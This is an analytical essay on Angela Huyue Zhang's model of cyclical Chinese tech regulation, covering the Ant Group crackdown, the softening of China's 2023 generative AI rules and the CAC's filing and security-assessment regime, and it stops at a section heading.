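# Angela Huyue Zhang's account of China's generative AI regulation

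## Zhang's work and the model of regulatory cycles

Angela Huyue Zhang is a legal scholar who studies how the Chinese state regulates technology companies and, more recently, artificial intelligence. She grew up in China, took law degrees at Peking University and the University of Chicago, and practiced competition law in Brussels and London before becoming an academic. She held a post at the University of Hong Kong from 2017 to 2024 and has since been a professor at the University of Southern California (Zhang, curriculum vitae, 2024). Her first book, on Chinese competition law, came out in 2021. *Agility Over Stability* (2022), a law review article, examines the campaign against China's internet companies, and the book *High Wire* (March 2024) builds a general model from that campaign. She turned to AI in the article *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*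 (2024). She also writes a regular column for the commentary outlet Project Syndicate (Hardesty, *From TikTok to tech policy*, 2026).

Zhang's central claim is that Chinese regulation moves in cycles in which officials leave an industry alone for years, then punish it hard and fast, then back off. She places the Interim Measures, China's 2023 rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), in the lenient part. She bases this judgement on a model drawn from the consumer internet industry.

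### The regulator and its earlier rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, is both a Party and a state body and leads on rules for online content and generative AI. Zhang told Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that the CAC worries most about online services large enough to mobilise public opinion, and that it has required such services to undergo a security assessment since 2018. An incident that year shows why officials paid attention to recommendation software. In April 2018, Chinese app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, over inappropriate content. ByteDance blamed its algorithms, which picked items by users' preferences and popularity, regardless of quality or truth.

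China regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes before it regulated generative AI. The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, and those on deepfakes (realistic images, sound or video that software has made or altered) took effect on 10 January 2023. Sheehan (2023), in a study for the Carnegie Endowment, ranks China's AI rules among the earliest and most detailed in the world.

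The CAC's strength is disputed. In *High Wire*, Zhang describes it as short of staff and resources compared with older ministries. Yeo, reviewing the book in *Pacific Affairs*, finds this hard to reconcile with earlier chapters, which describe the CAC as a politically powerful "supra-regulator" with close ties to the Party. Both descriptions can be true, since an agency may have the authority to stop almost anything without having enough engineers to examine most of it.

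### The dynamic pyramid model

The book's title comes from the political scientist Andrew Nathan, who compared an authoritarian regime to acrobats who must perform flawlessly on a high wire. Zhang imagines the acrobats standing in a human pyramid and calls her account the dynamic pyramid model. Its three features are hierarchy in the system's structure, volatility in the regulatory process and fragility in the outcomes. Zhang told Hendrix that she wanted something more durable than a description of the law, because China's legal texts and the intensity of enforcement keep changing.

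The pyramid has four groups, with Party leaders in Beijing at the top. They want economic growth, social stability and national strength because their claim to rule rests on all three. They have enormous power to act but lack knowledge. Because they are generalists, they delegate most decisions and depend on others to tell them when something is going wrong.

That task falls to the regulators on the second tier, who know their industries far better. But their superiors decide their careers, and an official who reports trouble in an industry that Beijing has just praised takes a risk for little reward. Agencies also compete for jurisdiction. In Zhang's account, the anti-corruption campaign that Xi Jinping's administration began in 2012 worsened the problem by making officials afraid to take any initiative that might turn out to be a mistake.

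Companies occupy the third tier and want room to grow. They seldom challenge an agency in court, but look for gaps in the rules, play ministries off against each other and recruit allies. Some of these allies are politically connected investors who buy in early and then share the company's interest in light regulation. Others are former officials and academics who know what policy is coming and can argue the company's case. At the bottom are the consumers, small merchants, drivers and couriers who use the platforms or earn a living through them. They experience the harms directly, but most of their claims are too small to be worth pursuing, and censorship limits public complaint. Their grievances tend to reach the authorities only after becoming a scandal or a protest.

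This hierarchy explains why regulation swings between neglect and excess. While the leaders favour an industry, officials gain nothing by intervening, so they do little and report little. Harms accumulate until one grows into a crisis that the leaders cannot miss. Once the leaders signal their displeasure, the same career motive drives officials to show how severe they can be, with hardly any judicial review to restrain them. Zhang credits systems theory as an inspiration, and the pattern resembles other cases of delayed feedback, such as a thermostat that reads the temperature an hour late and so overheats the room before letting it get too cold.

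Volatility in turn makes the results fragile. Sudden crackdowns frighten investors and founders, who cannot tell what will come next, and the damage spreads well beyond the original target. News of that damage moves up the hierarchy as slowly as news of the original problem did, so when the leaders finally change course, the result is likely to be another abrupt policy change.

Reviewers describe different mechanisms for the final link, from fragility back to intervention. Yan (2025), in a review of *High Wire*, reports Zhang's conclusion that each intervention creates the conditions for the next. In this version, regulators relax after a crackdown and new harms build up. Yeo's reading is that the party-state uses the loss of market confidence to justify stepping in further, so its direct role grows even while the pressure on companies eases. Zhang's account of the years after 2020 includes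 both mechanisms.

A full cycle has three phases:

- **Lax regulation.** Leaders promote an industry, agencies hold back, and harms accumulate out of the leaders' sight.
- **Crackdown.** A crisis or a provocation brings the leaders in, and agencies rush to act, often beyond what the problem requires.
- **Easing.** The economic damage becomes plain to the leaders, who call off the campaign.

Zhang had developed most of this model by 2022. In *Agility Over Stability* she presented a "HAPPY" model, an acronym for a hierarchical process, adaptable leaders, parochial regulators, pliant firms and a public that must yelp to be heard. It already included the four tiers and the information lag. The later model drops the separate trait for each group and adds fragility, a feature of outcomes. That addition makes sense because the article appeared when the consequences of the campaign were only starting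 to show, and Zhang began writing the book in earnest once the government had signalled that the campaign was over.

### The tech crackdown as the worked case

The lax phase lasted for most of the 2010s. In 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched an "Internet Plus" plan to spread digital technology through older industries, and its annual reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020 urged a tolerant and cautious approach to regulating platforms. Companies often launched first and obtained approval later. Alipay, the payment service created by Jack Ma's company Alibaba, operated in a legal grey area until the central bank recognised such services in 2010. The retailer JD.com complained to the antitrust authority that Alibaba was forcing merchants to choose between the two platforms, a practice dating from 2015, but the authority opened no formal antitrust investigation until late 2020.

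Online lending between individuals went through a smaller version of the cycle. The number of lending platforms grew from 50 to 2,595 between 2011 and 2015, while it was unclear which regulator was in charge. Then Ezubao, one of the largest, turned out to be a Ponzi scheme that had defrauded more than 900,000 people of almost 50 billion yuan, and protests broke out in 34 cities. By late 2020 the banking regulators had all but closed the sector.

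Lobbying also weakened rules between draft and final text, and Zhang gives three examples. The drafters of the E-Commerce Law of 2018 dropped or diluted many of the stricter duties on platforms. An early version of the ride-hailing rules required companies to sign labour contracts with drivers, but the final version allowed other arrangements. In February 2021, with the crackdown already under way, the antitrust authority removed several provisions from its platform guidelines that would have made cases easier to prove. This last example complicates a simple division into phases, because the regulator gave way to companies during a harsh one. A softened final text alone is therefore weak evidence of which phase an industry is in.

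The turning point came with Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that ran Alipay and was about to hold the largest share offering in history. Ant arranged small loans online, but banks put up about 98 percent of the money, so Ant stood to lose little if borrowers defaulted. It also presented itself as a technology company, which brought it a much higher valuation than a bank could expect. On 24 October 2020, Ma gave a speech in Shanghai accusing state banks of a "pawn shop" mentality and mocking the international accords on bank capital as a club for the elderly. In Zhang's account, regulators then stopped withholding information and took the matter to the top leadership.

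On 2 November the central bank and the banking regulator published draft rules on online microlending, which produced roughly half of Ant's profits, according to Caixin Global's *What Blew Up the Ant Group IPO?* (2020). Financial regulators summoned Ma the same day. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the offering, two days before trading was due to start, and Ant also withdrew the Hong Kong half, as BloombergQuint reports in *Why China Changed the Rules on Jack Ma's Ant Group*.

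It is less clear whether the speech led to the draft or the draft led to the speech. Zhang thinks Ma gave the speech as a last attempt to head off tighter rules. Sources close to the regulators told Caixin Global that the regulators published the draft in reaction to the speech (*What You Need to Know About Ant Group's Suspended IPO*, 2021). The central bank had been working on stricter rules for financial technology companies since 2018, so Ma had reason to expect new rules, and the speech may have affected only when the draft was published.

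This history fits the model less neatly than the rest of the crackdown does. The central bank was informed and active during the lax phase. It issued a series of rules and notices in the summer of 2020, and since 2017 a commission under a vice premier had existed to stop new financial products from falling into gaps between regulators. Zhang attributes this to the central bank's role as lender of last resort, which makes it pay for failures in a way that other agencies do not. Her explanation is persuasive, but it amends the model by making how long a regulator stays quiet depend on who bears the consequences of failure as well as on hierarchy. By the same reasoning, one would expect the CAC, which answers for online content, to act early on content and late on most other harms.

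Elsewhere the campaign spread much as the model predicts. On 11 December 2020 the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, made stronger antitrust enforcement a priority. On Christmas Eve the antitrust authority announced an investigation of Alibaba in a single sentence on its website. Alibaba's shares fell by more than 13 percent on the next trading day. The company lost over $100 billion in market value, about thirty-five times the $2.8 billion fine that followed in April 2021. Zhang told Hendrix that the shares rose when the fine came. She believes the authority meant to inflict the reputational damage, and the case shows how much an agency can harm a Chinese company before imposing any penalty. In July 2021 the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares began trading in New York. Other agencies moved against food delivery, social media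 and private tutoring.

Estimates of the crackdown's cost vary. Project Syndicate's interviewer put it at more than $1 trillion in market value, in an exchange that The Strategist republished as *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*. Resnikoff's (2024) review, *High Wire*, gives figures that imply about the same loss, with market value falling from $2.5 trillion at the 2020 peak to $1.4 trillion in 2022. Zhang, at the start of the book, puts the loss at $2 trillion between early 2021 and March 2022. The estimates probably differ because they cover different dates and companies. Technology shares also fell worldwide in 2022, so the crackdown cannot account for the whole loss. The drop in new investment is at least as informative. By Resnikoff's figures, investment in the Chinese internet industry fell from $49 billion to $10 billion between 2021 and 2022.

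The government sent clear signals of easing in early 2022, about eighteen months after the Ant affair.

The China specialists Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette explain the campaign differently. They pointed out that inequality and gaps in regulation had existed for years, and concluded that Xi's administration wanted to give officials a chance to prove their loyalty before the 2022 Party congress. More sympathetic observers saw China catching up with Western efforts to restrain large platforms. Zhang considers both views incomplete. She also gives considerable weight to officials showing loyalty, but unlike Naughton and Blanchette, she thinks the leaders acted mostly out of real concern about financial risk. The central bank's long effort to rein in Ant supports her account of how the campaign began, but it explains much less about why the campaign spread to tutoring and food delivery companies.

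### What the campaign achieved

Zhang became more critical of the crackdown over time. In the 2022 article, she credited it with strengthening financial, antitrust and data regulation, and with giving merchants, drivers and couriers more bargaining power against the platforms. She thought it seemed to have restored some of the balance between innovation and regulation, but doubted that the gains would last. By the time of the Project Syndicate interview, she saw "few, if any, positive outcomes". The crackdown had brought in no new competitors and seemed to have entrenched the old ones, while investors had pulled back from consumer technology. The state had meanwhile gained influence through "golden shares", which are stakes that government-backed funds or companies take in key subsidiaries of the large platforms. These stakes give officials a say over content and other business decisions.

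She also argued there that the antitrust authorities should have acted a decade earlier, when Alibaba and Tencent were buying up rivals. Many of those deals used an offshore holding structure that let companies avoid limits on foreign investment. The authorities would not review the mergers for fear of appearing to legalise the structure, and by 2020 the two companies had become too entrenched for a fine to change the market much.

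The hardest result to judge is the shift of capital from consumer apps to what Chinese policymakers call hard technology, such as chips. In Yan's reading, Zhang counts this shift among the campaign's benefits in *High Wire*. In June 2024, however, Zhang told Hendrix that the crackdown had perhaps widened the technological gap with the United States, because the weakened internet giants were still China's most competitive technology companies. Both effects are possible, since more money may have reached chip start-ups while the companies best placed to build AI had less to spend.

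### Objections to the model and the book

Yan mainly objects to Zhang's vocabulary. Zhang writes of regulatory campaigns, attacks and headaches, and Yan doubts that much of this is regulation in the Western sense. Yan did research inside Chinese online companies before the CAC existed. Staff there followed daily censorship instructions that propaganda officials sent to their phones, the companies typically kept a room for the police, and the police could end a dispute by unplugging the broadband. Yan sees little change since then, and adds that companies must now host Party branches that control their major operations.

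Zhang had partly answered this objection a year earlier, when she told Hendrix why she looked beyond the written law. A broad sense of "regulation" suits a model of how officials behave. But the objection does reveal a limit of the model, because Zhang also says that China has been strict about online speech from the start. In the lax years, officials were lenient about mergers, lending, labour and data, but never about political content. Anyone who applies the model to a technology that produces text has to say whether the controls that are supposed to loosen and tighten are those on business or those on political content.

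Yan also regrets that Zhang devotes very little of the book to her findings from the more than 1,000 Chinese court judgments she collected, which involve large platforms and cover matters from unfair competition to unpaid loans. Zhang holds that Chinese courts appear to favour the large platforms, which is one of her reasons for placing users at the bottom of the pyramid. A systematic analysis of the judgments could have tested directly whether they do. Without it, the model relies heavily on narrative cases and press reports, which can show that a mechanism is plausible but are much weaker evidence of how often it operates.

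Yeo criticizes a different part of the book, the chapters on how platforms govern themselves. Platforms decide most disputes between buyers and sellers, because the sums are too small for court. Zhang argues that fear of state intervention has pushed companies to share out this power internally, and that authoritarian regulation can therefore foster more democratic self-governance. Yeo doubts this because the companies seem to be protecting their own operations more than their customers. Zhang also attributes the change to companies' insecurity, so the two hardly differ on motive. Whether the arrangement can be called democratic depends instead on whether users can reach a decision that the company dislikes and see it carried out.

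Yeo finds the feedback loop a convincing account of the crackdown, but asks under what conditions lax regulation becomes harsh. Zhang has applied the model to property, private tutoring, the one-child policy and Covid controls as well as to technology. That range suggests she has found something general about Chinese government. It also makes the model hard to refute, because the model sets no limit on how long a lax phase can last or how large a crisis must be to end one.

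## How the 2023 rules were softened, and what Zhang infers

Zhang argues that China's regulation of generative AI is in a lax phase, and begins by comparing two legal texts. The CAC published draft rules on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 10 July the CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures, which were much milder. Zhang reads the changes as a message to investors, officials and judges that the government wants the industry to grow. The argument circulated as a working paper in 2024, and Zhang's CV from that September lists the article as forthcoming in the *Columbia Journal of Transnational Law*.

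### What changed between April and July

*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) gives the draft in Chinese and English. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, compares the draft with the final version. Their comparison largely agrees with Zhang's, but the agreement is weaker support for her account because Zeng was also the research assistant on her article.

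| Matter | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Art. 2: services to the public; express exemption for research and internal use |
| Accuracy of output | Art. 4: content must be "true and accurate" | Art. 4: providers must take measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Art. 7: providers must ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Art. 7: providers must take effective measures to improve quality |
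| Forbidden output | Art. 15: filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar means | Art. 14: stop it, remove it and report it; no three-month deadline |
| Users who break the rules | Art. 19: suspend or end service, even for breaches of business ethics or "social virtue" | Art. 14: illegal activity only; warnings and restricted functions also possible |
| Profiling of users | Art. 11: forbidden | Art. 11: no such ban |
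| Security assessment and filing | Art. 6: every service to the public | Art. 17: only services able to influence or mobilise the public |
| Penalties beyond existing laws | Art. 20: suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: suspension, no fine |
| Promotion of development | Art. 3: support for basic technologies | Arts. 3, 5 and 6: "tolerant and cautious" supervision, wider applications, shared data and computing power |
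| Political content | Art. 4: output must reflect core socialist values | Art. 4: the same duty, now for users as well |

The change in the duty of accuracy probably mattered most to developers. Language models produce likely text, which is sometimes false, and no developer knew how to eliminate this fault. Under the draft, a single false answer could have put a provider in breach. Zhang describes the final standard as closer to negligence, which depends on whether the provider took reasonable precautions. Dropping the three-month deadline also saved companies money, because retraining a large model is expensive.

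The narrowing of scope is less clear-cut than Zhang suggests. She calls the exemption for research and enterprise use extremely important, and The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) describes the words "to the public" as an important addition. But the phrase was already in the draft. Huang and colleagues translate the draft as covering the development and use of generative AI products and, separately, services to the public. The Chinese sentence can equally be read as covering only those who develop or use such products to serve the public, as Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* (2023) summarised it at the time. The final version settled the point in the companies' favour. This helps a bank that wants an in-house chatbot, but it is more a clarification than a retreat. Enterprise AI also remains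 subject to some rules because, as Sun and Zeng point out, the earlier ones on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms apply whether or not a service is open to the public.

The narrower filing duty, which covers only services that can influence public opinion, is a more substantial concession. The draft had already required a security assessment for every service offered to the public, although Sun and Zeng present the assessment as offsetting the milder penalties. A general-purpose chatbot can presumably influence public opinion, so the change helps the makers of narrow tools more than it helps a company like Baidu.

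Some of the clauses on development also had a basis in the draft. Its Article 3 promised state support for home-grown algorithms and frameworks, and part of the final Article 6 expands on that promise. The final rules added encouragement of applications in every industry, plans for shared computing power and public training data, and a commitment to "tolerant and cautious" supervision. According to the translation in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the opening article gained the law on scientific and technological progress as a legal basis, but also the protection of national security as a purpose.

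The authorities gave up almost nothing on political content. Both versions demand conformity with core socialist values and forbid subversion, separatism and the promotion of extremism. Zhang repeats a joke from China's tech circles that companies must teach machines how not to speak as well as how to speak. The final version also applies the content rules to users, obliges providers to report illegal content, and lets the CAC have non-compliant foreign services blocked. Sun and Zeng think the new inspection clause is stricter in one respect, because they read it as requiring companies to hand over actual training data and algorithms, where the draft had asked for descriptions. The softening was therefore selective. It favoured companies over users as well as over the regulator, since the final version dropped a ban on profiling that had protected users.

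### The expressive power of law

Zhang builds on *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), by the American legal scholar Richard McAdams. Most theories of legal compliance stress fear of punishment or belief that the authorities are legitimate. McAdams argues that law can also change behaviour by coordinating people and by informing them.

Coordination works through what the game theorist Thomas Schelling called focal points. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a collision and hardly care who keeps to which side. A rule to keep right solves their problem even with no police nearby, because each expects the other to follow it. The information function depends on what a law's passage reveals. If a bill passes despite opposition, onlookers learn which side is stronger and may adjust their plans before anyone enforces the law.

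Zhang gives three reasons why these effects matter more in China than elsewhere. One is that policy outranks law. Officials and judges answer to their superiors, and Chinese lawyers like to say that law decides small cases while politics decides big ones. When the law is vague, people search every change for hints about policy, and even what it omits can be informative.

Her best example is the variable interest entity, or VIE, the offshore structure that Chinese internet companies used to raise foreign money despite limits on foreign ownership. Foreign investors buy shares in a holding company, usually in a tax haven such as the Cayman Islands. Its Chinese subsidiary signs contracts with a separate company, which runs the business and passes on the profits. The government had never clearly allowed or forbidden this. In 2015 the Ministry of Commerce proposed a foreign investment law with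 stricter controls on VIEs. The final law of 2019 left those provisions out, and many investors and lawyers concluded that the government meant to tolerate the structure. Investors could infer from the omission that VIEs would survive for now, but it didn't guarantee lenient regulation, and the tech crackdown began within two years.

Zhang's second reason is that legislation takes more effort than a policy statement. Chinese ministries often contradict one another, so a text many of them have agreed on is better evidence of where the government stands than a speech by one official. Higher-ranking laws require the agreement of more powerful people. Zhang says this is why American trade negotiators pressed China between 2018 and 2020 to change its national laws.

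Finally, law mobilises officials. Enforcement campaigns in China typically open with new rules, from which every agency learns what the priority is. In November 2020 the antitrust authority issued draft guidelines on platforms about a week after the draft rules on microlending, and other agencies understood that they should be tough on technology companies. But both texts were only drafts, which are much easier to issue than finished laws. Officials must have responded mainly because of what they already believed about the leaders' mood, so it is hard to say how much the legal form adds to the effect.

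### From a milder text to a pro-growth signal

Applied to the Interim Measures, Zhang's argument has four steps:

1. The final rules are much milder than the April draft.
2. They became milder because the ministries that promote industry out-bargained the CAC.
3. The result shows that the leadership puts growth first, and the government meant it as a signal.
4. Agencies and courts will follow the signal and treat AI companies leniently.

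The texts support the first step of Zhang's argument, except on political content. Her claim about bargaining has weaker support. Zhang describes three ministries as a counterweight to the CAC: the Ministry of Science and Technology, which is responsible for the 2017 national AI plan; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. All three signed the final version. Zhang takes their signatures and the new reference to the science and technology law as signs that the rules were a compromise after "intense negotiations". However, she infers the negotiations from the result and cites no account of the talks.

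Co-signing alone proves little because it is the CAC's normal practice, according to Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). The CAC writes the draft, often with experts from other ministries' think tanks, and brings those ministries in as signatories at the end to win their support and strengthen enforcement. The industry ministry had already signed the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The science ministry and the planning agency had signed neither, so their signatures on the final version in July 2023 do support Zhang's inference. But before that version came out, Sheehan expected the science ministry to gain influence for a more ordinary reason, that the draft regulated model training and so touched on research.

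By Sun and Zeng's chronology, the consultation closed on 10 May and the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, which does not suggest a long fight. The development ministries may have won quickly or made their case while the consultation was still open, or the CAC may have needed little persuading. In September 2023, after complaints from businesses, the CAC proposed to exempt most transfers of data abroad from security assessment. Zhang cites that proposal as another sign of easing, but it also shows the supposed hardliner proposing to loosen one of its own rules.

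One rival explanation is that the April draft was unworkable. Sheehan called its standard for training data potentially impossible to meet, since developers collect text from millions of websites, and noted that ensuring accurate output was an unsolved technical problem. A regulator would have had to change those clauses even if it had no wish to send a signal. But this cannot explain why the ban on profiling disappeared, because companies could have obeyed it. Nor does it explain why the fine was removed. The maximum was 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), which would hardly have troubled a large company, so removing it looks more like a signal than a fix for an unworkable rule.

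Ordinary consultation explains more of the changes. Sun and Zeng attribute several of them to comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes with ties to the industry ministry and other authorities. The China Project also says the softer wording probably came from consultation with the industry. Companies had shaped AI rules before. According to Sheehan, Tencent popularised the bland term "deep synthesis", which replaced "deepfakes" in the 2022 regulation. Consultation and bargaining are hard to separate when a ministry's own institute is among those commenting, but the difference affects what an outsider may conclude. If regulators gave way to good arguments or persistent lobbying, an outsider can learn from the final text who had access to them, but much less about what the leaders wanted.

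Sheehan's account of Chinese rule-making offers a third reading, in which regulators issue a narrow rule, see what it misses, and issue another. They finished the deepfake rules five days before ChatGPT appeared, and within five months the CAC had drafted new rules. Regulators who expect to revise a rule soon can start with a mild one and learn from it, even if they have not decided that growth comes first. Later events fit this pattern. A University of Cologne blog reports that in April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued separate rules for AI services that simulate human companionship, and that these rules treat emotional dependence as a distinct category of risk.

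None of this rules out a deliberate signal, and the leaders had a motive to send one. The economy was weak in 2023, youth unemployment passed 20 percent in June, and the tech crackdown had left investors nervous. But Sheehan, again writing before the final version, found no sign that Xi had personally directed the AI rules. In his account, Xi sets the general direction and officials avoid contradicting his stated wishes. On that view, the Interim Measures show only what the leaders were willing to accept, which is a weaker conclusion than Zhang's. The Measures also rank low by Zhang's own test because they are departmental rules, not a national law.

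A signal can work even if nobody planned it, provided its audience reads it the same way. Lawyers read the softened rules that way. The law firm Zhong Lun's *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations* found the final rules more tolerant of immature services than the draft, and the legal scholar Zhang Linghan wrote in July 2023 that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security. It is less clear whether investors changed their behaviour, and Angela Zhang gives no investment figures from before and after the rules.

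The timing weakens Zhang's evidence for coordination. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed laws to promote AI in 2022, as she acknowledges, and Beijing announced support for generative AI in May 2023, while the strict draft was still under consideration. Beijing was home to 38 of the country's 70 large language models that month, which gave the city government reason enough to support the industry. The Interim Measures therefore did not prompt local officials to act, though they may have reassured them.

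Zhang's prediction that agencies and courts will be lenient follows from her broader model, in which officials take their cues from above. Those cues can change quickly, as the tech crackdown showed. The antitrust authority fined Alibaba only two months after softening its platform guidelines. The State Council had also called for a "tolerant and cautious" approach to internet platforms until just before the crackdown. Officials may well follow such a phrase while it matches the leaders' mood, but it will not protect a company once that mood changes.

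Zhang concedes much of this. Because many of the AI rules are only interim, she writes, their "commitment value is not very strong", which weakens both the signal and the coordination, particularly in the long run. The Interim Measures have lasted longer than their name suggests. DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026) still listed them among China's current rules in January 2026. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that the legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but that no official draft of a comprehensive law has appeared. The legislature did add an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. The article calls for support for innovation but also for stronger risk prevention and security supervision, so if a higher-ranking law sends a stronger signal, as Zhang maintains, the strongest signal so far is mixed.

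### Strict on content, lenient on industry

Zhang calls the overall pattern a bifurcated approach, with strict control of AI-generated content but leniency towards the industry in other respects. Ma (2024), in *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty*, describes a similar "dual-track" approach but divides it partly by level of government. In Ma's account, the central authorities both restrict and promote AI, while local ones only promote it. Zhang's division by subject fits the Interim Measures better because it explains why some clauses of a single central document were softened and others were not.

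Zhang's article is inconsistent about how information control relates to support for industry. In the introduction, she describes the state as pursuing "strict information control" alongside industry-friendly regulation. In the conclusion, she writes that in practice regulators "have prioritized development rather than strict information control", which treats the two aims as competing. A comparison of the draft and final rules supports only the introduction, because the ban on subversive and separatist content survived and now covers more people. One could object that the duty of accuracy, which did soften, was also a form of information control, since the CAC polices false information too.

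Zhang's discussion of training data shows that the two aims compete. High-quality Chinese text is scarce, and developers who make up the shortage with uncensored material increase the risk that their models will produce politically unacceptable output. A regulator that put development first would have to forgive some of those errors, but the wording of the Interim Measures does not assure companies that the CAC will do so.

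## The filing regime as a test of the argument

The CAC's conduct is more informative than the wording of the rules. The filing regime is a good place to observe that conduct because the CAC uses it to decide which services may reach the public. If Zhang is right about leniency, the CAC should approve services quickly, loosen its checks over time, and turn few companies away.

### What a provider has to do

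Article 17 requires providers of generative AI services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (translated by the Library of Congress, 2023) to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. The article sets no threshold, such as a minimum number of users. A general-purpose chatbot clearly qualifies, but a program that only retouches photographs probably does not.

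The CAC runs a separate filing for the generative AI service as a whole, which article 17 does not mention by name. Officials call it *bei'an* (putting something on record). Zhang calls it licensing, with some justification, because a provider must complete it before launch. The provider applies through the local CAC office, and the national CAC completes the filing and publishes it. Once a product is on the market, its provider must display the model's name and filing number, according to the CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

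The details of the assessment come from a technical standard. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued the first version in February 2024. Under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the provider tests its own service and submits a report when it files. A national standard based on that document, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It has three main tests:

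- **Training data.** The provider samples each source before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the source is off limits. The provider samples again after collection, with the same limit, and then filters everything before training.
- **Output.** At least 90 percent of sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks on the standard's list. This applies to the model's raw output, before any later filter has removed bad answers.
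- **Refusals.** The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to draw out illegal content. It must answer all others.

The list of risks includes copyright infringement, leaks of personal data and algorithmic bias as well as political content. A 90 percent pass mark allows companies some errors, which the Interim Measures do not. This allowance applies only to the test. Once the service is running, article 14 still requires the provider to remove and report illegal content. The rule on refusals also prevents companies from passing simply by building a chatbot that declines to discuss anything sensitive.

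The standard has less legal force than its role in filing suggests. *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes the 2024 version as mandatory. Its successor is formally only a recommended standard, as the GB/T in its number indicates. But *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, explains that following a recommended standard can bring a presumption of compliance. A company that wants the CAC's approval therefore has little reason to use a different test.

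Many of the companies that must pass this test helped to write it. Baidu, Baichuan, SenseTime, Alibaba and the start-up Zhipu helped draft the 2024 version, and DeepSeek joined for the 2025 one. Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who called the failure to develop AI the greatest threat to security, is listed as a drafter of both. The companies are unlikely to have agreed to pass marks they could not meet, which supports Angela Zhang's view of the regime. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear whether the stricter measures can be enforced, given fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release models.

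### Three procedures that are easy to confuse

Discussions of Chinese "AI registration" often mix up three procedures.

| Procedure | What it puts on record | Who must complete it | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | An algorithm | Providers of recommendation or deepfake services able to influence the public, and suppliers of deepfake technology with the same potential | The CAC's algorithm registry |
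| Generative AI filing | A generative AI service and its security assessment | Providers of public services able to influence the public | The national CAC |
| Registration | An application or function that directly uses a filed model | The provider of that application | The local CAC office |

The procedures overlap because the deepfake rules apply to much more than fake videos. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), lists the generation of text, speech, music, images and virtual people among the techniques the rules cover. A chatbot may therefore need both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing.

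Confusing the two leads to large errors. By August 2024, according to figures that Wang and colleagues cite, the lists held 1,919 deepfake algorithms, 446 other algorithms, 188 generative AI services and 26 local entries. The total, 2,579, is almost fourteen times the number of generative AI services that had completed a national filing.

A company that trains its own model and opens a chatbot to the public has to check its data sources, test the model's answers, write the assessment report and apply through the local CAC office, then wait for the national CAC's decision. It must also file the algorithm.

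A bank that builds an assistant for its own staff doesn't have to do any of this, because the Interim Measures don't apply to a service that isn't offered to the public. The model's size and whether anyone has filed it make no difference. If the bank later adds the assistant to its customer app, the exemption ends, and the bank has to consider whether the service could influence public opinion.

In the third example, a start-up's travel app sends users' questions to another company's filed model and displays the answers. If the app falls under article 17, the start-up registers it with the local office and does not need a national filing. But the underlying model must be filed, which rules out an American model that nobody has filed in China. It is less clear whether local registration is enough for a start-up that retrains the model before using it, because the CAC describes that procedure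 as being for products that use a filed model directly.

### Zhang's evidence of easing

Zhang argues that the filing requirement has not significantly impeded major AI companies. On 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the rules took effect, the CAC cleared 11 companies, including Baidu, SenseTime and Baichuan. By January 2024, more than 40 models and related applications had approval.

The quick approval of the first 11 companies shows that the CAC wanted leading companies on the market promptly, but not that the review was light. Zhang also cites lawyers who found the security assessment notably stricter than earlier ones for online services and said it demanded detailed information and considerable time. A company could hardly start and finish such an assessment in 16 days, so the first 11 had presumably been preparing with the CAC's knowledge while the rules were still in draft.

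Zhang's most direct evidence comes from interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023. The lawyers had observed that many AI companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, and no longer needed a licence before launch. Zhang describes this as a significant easing that put growth ahead of strict regulation. She does not say how many people she interviewed or, more importantly, which kinds of company they meant.

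The lawyers may have been describing the lighter procedure for products built on filed models, which ends at the local office. Or they may have meant ordinary filings, since a company with its own model also deals with the local office, at least at first. Neither explanation would amount to a general easing.

Later records support this narrower reading. In February 2024, two months after the interviews, TC260 still expected providers to submit a full assessment report when they filed. It also required anyone building on another company's model to choose one that had been through filing, which makes sense only if the national review of those models was continuing. The August 2024 figures, 188 national filings and 26 local entries, also support it. There would probably be far more local entries if many companies had already escaped national review in late 2023, although local offices may have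 been slow to publish their lists. The interviews are therefore reasonable evidence that regulators eased requirements for derivative products, but weak evidence that they did so for the models themselves.

### Forty models out of 238

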